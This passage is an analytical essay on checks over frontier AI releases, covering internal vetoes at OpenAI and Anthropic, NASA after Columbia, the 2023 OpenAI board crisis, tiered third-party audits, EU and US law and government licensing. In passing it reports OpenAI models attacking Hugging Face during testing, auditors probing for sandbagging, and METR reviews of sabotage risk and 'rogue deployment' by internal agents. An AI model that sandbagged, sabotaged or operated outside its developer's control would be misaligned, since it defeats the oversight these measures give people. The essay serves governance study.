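A veto also has to apply before public release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a power to block only public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around human oversight.

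#### OpenAI's advisory group, board committee and review gates

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto a release, since leadership can reject its recommendations. The 2025 framework sets a useful default by committing OpenAI not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But leadership makes the final decision on what is sufficient, so how much the default constrains executives depends on how they interpret it.

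The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board comes closer to having an independent power to block releases. In September 2024 OpenAI said that this committee, which Altman had left, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, as a condition of not opposing OpenAI's corporate restructuring, Delaware's attorney general insisted that the committee be able to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This gives the committee a veto over the executives, with some legal backing. Its weakness is that its members are part-time directors who can stop only what they hear about in time.

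OpenAI changed its procedures again in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The reviews improve on the old procedures because they cover internal use and make staff stop and ask before going ahead. In September, OpenAI had already argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

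A gate gives reviewers a veto only if their refusal is binding. If leadership can still accept or reject their advice, as in the 2025 framework, the November gates have changed the timing of the decision, but leadership still makes it. The effect of the 35-second emergency stop on power inside the company also depends on who may use it and who may restart the job, though the switch is valuable in an accident.

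#### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group because the officer makes the final decision with the chief executive. If both must agree, either can block a release. The officer's independence is less clear. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knows the models well and has the standing to refuse a chief executive. He also had a founder's stake in the company and responsibility for the research under review, so the appointment fails the test of a separate reporting line.

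The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, have no financial stake in Anthropic but little direct power to block a release. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trust can veto a release only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models. Otherwise, it can ask for an outside review or choose directors who might eventually replace the chief executive, but neither would stop an imminent launch. Anthropic has also disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of its stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so investors could remove this restraint, though no single executive could.

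### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to create a power of this kind after losing the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds into the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The damage caused Columbia to break up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

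The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the orbiter, but it had done so on flight after flight, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. The shuttle programme had to meet the schedule, but it could also waive its own technical requirements, and it provided much of the funding for safety staff. During the flight, engineers found that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule required managers to prove that it was safe.

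The investigators recommended an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the technical standards, have sole authority to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Apart from the lack of protected tenure, these features closely match the conditions for a real veto.

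NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named experts called warrant holders. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, the agency dropped that system and spread the authority through its field centres, with separate lines for engineering, safety and health. The people who hold the authority still get their funding from outside the projects they oversee. Decisions that leave a safety risk in place require their formal agreement, and a disagreement can go up the hierarchy as far as the administrator.

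A June 2006 review for the launch of the shuttle Discovery soon tested the arrangement. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some pieces of foam on the tank. Griffin decided to fly. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

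In 2003, the engineers' concern about Columbia did not reach the top managers. In 2006, the concern about Discovery reached NASA's head, Griffin, who publicly overruled two named officials and took responsibility. The officials could not veto the launch, but they had much more than the power to make suggestions. Discovery's safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, since most shuttles that shed foam also landed safely.

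AI companies would find parts of NASA's system hard to copy. NASA's administrator answers to the president and Congress and has no shareholders. NASA also requires formal consent from the people who will bear a risk to human life, such as the crew. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not its users, and nobody asks for their consent. A company that records overrides can hold the executives who made them to account, but it still lacks the consent of the people at risk.

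### The board crisis of November 2023

The best-known attempt to use a formal power against a frontier AI executive took place at OpenAI. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public no details.

Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the removal. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By 22 November Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him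 were leaving the board.

The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman is only an indirect precedent for a release veto, because the directors were not blocking a model. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They had the legal authority to remove him, but they lost because employees and an investor could make the decision too damaging to keep, and because they had not given anyone a reason to side with them.

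*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, it turned out that the safety board had approved only one. If directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what reviewers decided, a release can go ahead without the reviewers' approval even though no one has overruled them.

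The 2023 crisis is therefore stronger evidence against some designs than others. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everyone's job and savings. Delaying one model by a month threatens much less, if staff and investors accepted the rule beforehand and the reasons are given in writing. Directors whose only power is dismissal will either leave it unused or start a fight over the whole company. But the more commercially important a model is, the more a veto on its release will resemble the 2023 crisis, and the most capable models are likely to be the most valuable.

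### The argument for a veto

The case for giving an internal team a veto depends on five premises:

1. Insiders learn about some dangers before outsiders can.
2. The executives who decide have strong reasons to discount bad news.
3. Advice alone will sometimes fail to overcome those reasons.
4. Reviewers with the power to block would use it reasonably well.
5. The power would survive being used.

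The emails at OpenAI support the claims about early knowledge and executives' motives. The claim about motives is also supported by the Reuters report that some staff came away thinking management put competition before security, and by the account of David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), Robinson helped draft the company's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier releases. He wrote that OpenAI went from one launch to the next without the careful control he thought necessary. Constantin, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), reports Robinson's view that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, but few others know the process as well.

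Advice almost certainly fails sometimes, but it is harder to say how often, because the public hears about spectacular failures and cancelled products and rarely about a warning that led to another week of tests. A critic of vetoes could cite GPT-6.1 Astra to argue that better evidence and a more attentive board would be enough. That is a fair point about ordinary models, but it weakens as the possible harm grows, because executives who take good advice nine times out of ten can still do irreparable damage the tenth time.

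The premise about how reviewers would behave is less secure. A refusal could cost the company a fortune and cost the reviewer every friend in the building, so reviewers may become timid. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and D the cost of holding it back if it is safe. Blocking is the better choice when the expected harm exceeds the expected cost of delay:

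pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (D + H)

If H is 99 times as large as D, reviewers should block any model whose chance of being dangerous, p, is more than 1%. But their decisions also affect their own careers. If blocking a safe model does damage c to a reviewer's career, and approving a dangerous one does damage b, a reviewer who considered only their career would block when p exceeds c / (c + b). If c is 3 and b is 7, that threshold is 30%.

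These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the conditions for a veto are meant to work. Protected tenure lowers c. If c falls from 3 to 1, the reviewer blocks at 12.5%. A record of who approved what raises b, and if b also rises from 7 to 19, the threshold falls to 5%. But a reviewer with a job for life, who would take all the blame for a disaster and none for a delay, has a reason to block nearly everything. That would hold back safe models and give executives a good argument for abolishing the veto.

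Milder powers might make reviewers less timid. A reviewer who can order a two-week hold or one more test can act when the evidence is worrying but incomplete. Similarly, Scolese and O'Connor could object in writing at NASA in 2006 partly because their objection did not by itself ground the shuttle. But this also meant that a determined administrator could fly anyway. A company might let reviewers impose short holds on their own authority and refer longer ones to the board.

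The remaining objection is that the people a veto restrains can remove it. A chief executive may reorganise the team, and a board may rewrite the policy that created it. If the veto exists only in that policy, a revision can remove it. Companies revise these policies often, sometimes for good reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI noted that its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

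The objection that a company can remove an internal veto is strongest against a team that reports to the chief executive and weakest where someone outside management has to agree to the change. Anthropic's supermajority rule and Delaware's conditions on OpenAI both make removal harder, but not impossible. In November 2023, employees and investors defeated OpenAI's board even though its legal powers were intact. Still, a veto can be useful without being permanent. Directors, staff and perhaps an attorney general will notice if an executive abolishes a safety team's authority in order to launch a model, and they are less likely to notice if the executive only turns down a recommendation.

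## Accredited third-party audit

In a third-party audit, an outside firm checks a developer's safety claims. The developer's chief executive can reorganise or abolish an internal safety team but has much less power over an outside firm. The executive can refuse to hire the firm again but cannot reassign its staff or rewrite its findings. The audit's value depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they know what to look for.

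### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and accreditation

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between several activities that people often call "auditing". Evaluation measures or analyses properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. Suppose a developer states that its classifiers block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. An outside team evaluates the classifiers if it writes its own dangerous requests and counts the refusals, and verifies the claim if it reruns the developer's test to see whether the result is 99%. The team can do either without knowing who approved the release or whether someone left out a test with worse results.

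An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, by a qualified party, to establish whether its information is accurate or whether it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside testing does not meet this definition, since most evaluators in late 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users. Internal audit, which Schuett recommends, does not qualify either, because its staff are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

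Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a separate body's recognition that the certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that the assessment firm Schellman had certified its AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, had accredited Schellman to issue such certificates.

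That certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI, not whether a given model can help someone make a pathogen. An accredited auditor is therefore only as useful as the standard it audits against. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria for the safety of frontier models.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is correct about the model examined but wrong about the company, and they describe four ways this can happen.

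The auditors may examine a well-controlled flagship product while staff use a riskier research model with wider permissions. Even if they examine the right model, the developer may later give it a new tool or loosen a filter, so that the configuration in use is no longer the one they tested. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm as part of a system that makes many tool calls over a long task. A company with a well-protected public service may also protect its model weights badly, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors had tested.

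To avoid these errors, auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware matters partly because unexplained computing time could mean an undisclosed training run. Governance records show who made a decision and what incentives they had, which helps auditors judge how far to trust the documents they receive. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered them.

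### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level gives more confidence in the auditors' conclusion, even if it is unfavorable. For example, an AAL-3 audit could find, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
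| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; incident and decision records | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, all training data and continuing access to safety-related communications | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
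| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and physical sites at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. They run private tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, read the documents they receive and interview key staff about who reports to whom. A single organisation or small team can do this, with ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. The audit should find dangers that standard tests bring out, basic failures of the safeguards and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It will miss capabilities that only skilled testers can draw out and models that the company has chosen not to mention, and it cannot establish whether staff do what the paperwork describes.

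AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, attack the safeguards at greater length and examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They compare a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the deployed one to confirm that they match. They also read release checklists and ask staff in several departments how the company makes decisions in practice. The two OpenAI employees who complained to executives about poor monitoring could have raised the same concerns with such an auditor.

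An AAL-2 audit should catch negligence, selective reporting of good results and departures from policy in the areas it samples. It depends on those areas being representative and on the company not actively deceiving the auditors, so it could miss a hidden system or a long-running concealment. Brundage and colleagues want accredited organisations to do this work, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for any subcontractors. The auditors would need several sources of revenue and would have to disclose their terms of engagement. People moving between auditor and developer would have to wait through a cooling-off period.

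AAL-3 auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they review major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as these happen. They track the developer's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Several accredited auditors take part over multiple years, and someone other than the developer has to pay them. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. These measures should expose most concealment, provided the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could still fail if someone compromised the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply chain, or if several parties colluded.

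AAL-4 is for audits where a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat. Several independently selected teams, with no shared dependencies, carry out unannounced inspections. They use hardware that can attest to the software it is running, and destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. Such an audit should detect even fairly small secret training runs, but could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

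Brundage and colleagues took this last standard from arms control and suggest that AAL-4 audits might one day verify compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China. Accredited auditors would lead the work, but governments would probably have to be involved, and some auditors might need security clearances.

The cost estimates are loose, and those for the top two levels look low. Large banks pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year for work that doesn't involve taking chips apart. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and they described AAL-4 as infeasible when they wrote.

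They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but leave open which companies should face the top two levels. "Most advanced" could, for example, describe a company that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. "Frontier" means no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Both definitions compare a developer with its rivals, whereas a capability tier describes what a model can do. A model that helps novices make a biological weapon remains dangerous when competitors overtake it, but after a year it could fall outside the definition of frontier AI and so outside the recommended minimum. An audit requirement based on capability tiers would still cover that model, although someone would have to decide which tier it was in.

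### Who checks the auditors

An AAL-2 audit calls for accredited auditors, but in January 2026 the paper was still only recommending an accreditation programme for frontier AI. The estimate that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year mentioned only better protection for trade secrets and more standardised methods, not accreditation. A company could have commissioned an audit with AAL-2 access by then, but the auditors would have lacked the accreditation that AAL-2 calls for.

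The proposed programme would have several grades. The lowest would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, information security or alignment, the study of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Organisations would gain accreditation through their qualified staff and quality-control systems. People without a credential could still do limited technical work, which would let the field draw on university researchers and train them on the job.

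Accreditation means little if nobody can revoke it, so Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB, a non-profit, in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies in the United States. An AI version would set minimum standards with the government's final approval, grant and revoke accreditation, and fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which matters because AI companies offer very high salaries.

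An oversight body could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reached the same conclusion. This would cost almost as much as the original audit, so the body could do it only for a sample. But it would provide evidence that AI auditing lacks about how often competent auditors disagree.

Legislation for such a body could take years. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of auditors' work, which could check whether audits meet AEF-1, a first set of standards from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 covers disclosure of who did an evaluation, what they could examine and what they were forbidden to publish. It also requires that payment not depend on the result, though the question of who should pay auditors remains open.

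### Anthropic's external reviews

The third-party reviews closest to this kind of audit have involved Anthropic, which publishes a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outsider to review the whole report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it is past the company's threshold for automated research. The public version is significantly redacted if it omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the conclusions.

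The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. The rule is also narrow. A model past the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger a compulsory review unless it also crossed the threshold for automated research. A highly capable model would not trigger a compulsory review if Anthropic published nearly everything that mattered.

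The trust can fill these gaps. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, it has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with the board, and the trust must approve them. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review by the time of the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz urged it to do so next time.

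Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewers, their superiors and their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies.

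Reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally show them. Different reviewers may take different sections, as long as someone reads each one. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risks and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including accounts of how Anthropic treated them.

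The timing is less favourable, because the review arrives after the executives have made their decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report before the board and trust receive it. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this.

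A separate rule calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This is closer to a conventional audit, but it does not cover whether the outcomes were safe, so a company that held every required meeting could pass even if it made a poor decision at each one.

#### The pilot reviews

METR has conducted most of the pilots so far. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of them work at METR and so have an interest in that classification.

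In March 2026, a further review by METR (2026) covered the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, again unredacted. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the existing text and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This objection is relevant to the threshold that determines whether an outside review is compulsory.

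These reviews had some influence, since Anthropic revised or planned to revise both 2026 documents while METR was reviewing them. It is harder to say how much they reduced the risk. The May review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic already had.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a broader pilot, in which METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents would operate without the company's knowledge or control. Assessing internal agents avoids one of the abstraction errors, because the most capable agents may never reach the public. The pilot shows that four competitors can give one assessor access, but because they took part voluntarily, it doesn't show that an assessor could insist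 on it.

### Audit duties in European and American law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes company safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers have been slower to require someone outside the company to check that a policy works.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU goes furthest, through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must test these models for risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must also have independent external evaluators test for them.

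A signatory does not need outside evaluators if, for the risk in question, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. It is also exempt if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluators. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory that uses no outside evaluators must explain to the EU's AI Office which exemption applies.

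The first exemption saves developers from paying for a new evaluation after every minor update, but the developer initially judges whether the model is similar enough. The second allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives a developer that dislikes outside scrutiny little reason to help the field grow.

The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, sound information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. It does not require them to be accredited. They test a model, so in Brundage and colleagues' terms the code requires an evaluation, not an audit of the company.

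The evaluators cannot block a release, but their reports go to the European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act. It can also fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance another way.

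#### California, New York and other states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to mitigate those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that lies about its evaluators breaks the law, but SB 53 does not require it to commission an audit.

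California legislators have twice considered going further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and like that law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead of mandatory audits. Bills introduced in Michigan and Illinois in 2025 proposed annual third-party audits. New York City has required yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but these test for discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

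A mandate would also need standards for auditors to measure companies against. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules mostly require developers to have a safety policy but demand little of its contents, so an auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its policy even if the policy was weak. They suggest government purchasing as an intermediate step. A health or defence department could refuse to buy a system that had not been audited at a stated level, though this would not affect developers that don't sell to the government.

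### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

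Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
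3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This is much like the banks' lines of defence, with an outside auditor added but no public supervisor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and no penalties for companies that break it, though it leaves open turning its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned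 a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published them on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

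| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

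These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the audit itself has no deadline. The companies then have another month to adopt minimum standards, so an auditor who started work on 1 January might have no final standards to check the controls against. The board committees are due to meet by the end of January, though this is only an aim. An AAL-1 review could just about be ready by then, but an AAL-2 audit could not.

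A larger gap is that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. Her criticism is still sound, because the accord would allow both arrangements unless "independent" has a meaning that the signatories have not written down.

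The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty because engagements of different scope could satisfy the third layer. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests assesses one control, while interviewing staff and reading incident records assesses many more, including whether anyone responds to alarms. Outsiders could tell these engagements apart if the companies stated an assurance level when they announced their auditors.

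### If the auditor cannot stop a release

None of these arrangements gives the auditor a veto, but an auditor can still change what a company does, partly by finding faults that the company would rather fix than defend. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found problems that developers corrected before release. A company that expects an audit may also prepare better safeguards, although nobody has measured this effect for frontier AI.

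An auditor's main sanction is its published opinion. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. An opinion that includes "we could not confirm this claim" is awkward for a company that wants to sell to hospitals or buy insurance. This pressure is weaker on a developer with few outside customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized selling products.

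Audits can also do harm. A narrow review may reassure people about risks it didn't cover, and a company may be more willing to release a doubtful model once it can cite an auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require reports to state their scope, exclusions and assurance level, which helps careful readers, but many others will see only that the company "passed".

An audit has more effect when it reaches someone who can act on it. In the invented figures used earlier to compare assessors, the company remedied 34% of faults with an outside auditor who had no veto. If the same auditor's reports went to a team with a veto, which secured action 95% of the time, the share would rise to 54% (0.6 found × 0.95 reported × 0.95 acted on). The auditor would not need to find more faults or gain new powers.

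OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could fill this role, because Delaware's attorney general insisted that it be able to halt a release. The board committees in the White House accord could too, if the companies gave them the same power. The audit report would have to arrive in time for the committee to act on it, but under Anthropic's current procedure it comes after the executives have decided. A company could fix this without giving the auditor a veto by promising not to release a model until the committee had received the audit and answered the auditor's objections in writing.

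## Government licensing

Under licensing, an activity is illegal until a public authority permits it. This moves the final decision on a model from the developer to the state. A developer that goes ahead without permission breaks the law, even if its model turns out to be harmless and its auditors approved of it.

### Licences and weaker controls

Governments can be involved in a release without licensing it. The clearest way to tell the methods apart is by what happens if the authority does nothing.

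| Method | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give its name and details of its models | The developer may go ahead |
| Notification | Announce a particular step in advance | The developer may go ahead |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer access | The developer may go ahead |
| Mandatory access | Hand over the model for testing | The developer may go ahead after a set period |
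| Recall or emergency halt | Stop if ordered to | The developer may go ahead |
| Licensing | Obtain permission | The developer must wait |

If an agency has too few staff to examine a model, licensing will delay the model, while every other method will let it through.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, from July 2026, would create what the law firm King & Spalding calls "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and supporting software at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. They would also have to enter the model in a public registry, and refusing access would cost them at least $100,000 a day. But the NSA could only offer guidance, and developers could ignore it and would not have to wait for the NSA's tests to finish.

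Other proposals use the word "licence" loosely. A 2023 framework from the office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal called for a "licensing regime" in which developers of models such as GPT-4 would register with an independent body and maintain programmes for testing, risk management and incident reporting. This system would amount to licensing only if the body could refuse or cancel a registration. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would license auditors but only register developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

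### What a licence can cover

A government could license the developer, the training run, the model or a particular use of it.

To license a developer, the authority judges the organisation, including its security, staff and procedures for stopping unsafe work. One decision then covers many models, including those the developer never releases. The weakness is that a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

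A licence for a training run is the only kind that applies before the model exists, so it could reduce the risk of theft and of accidents during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. But the authority would often not yet know the model's capability tier and would have to base its decision on a forecast. In practice it would approve a plan that covers the size of the run, the security around it and the results that would make the developer stop.

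If a licence is required before deployment, the authority can test the finished model, so it has better evidence than at earlier stages. The law must define deployment. If the definition covers only public release, the company can use the model internally without permission. The law must also specify which changes to an approved model need a new licence.

Licensing particular uses of AI works best where the uses are few and known, such as reading medical scans or controlling part of a power grid. It does little about misuse, because people who want to make a biological weapon won't apply for a license.

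### Nuclear power and medicines

Nuclear regulators license plants at more than one stage. In the traditional American process, a company that wants to build a power plant first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis of the design and site. The NRC's staff question the company and write their own evaluation, and the commission holds a hearing before it decides. Inspectors then monitor construction. Before it can run the plant, the company also needs an operating licence, for which it must submit a final safety analysis of what it has built.

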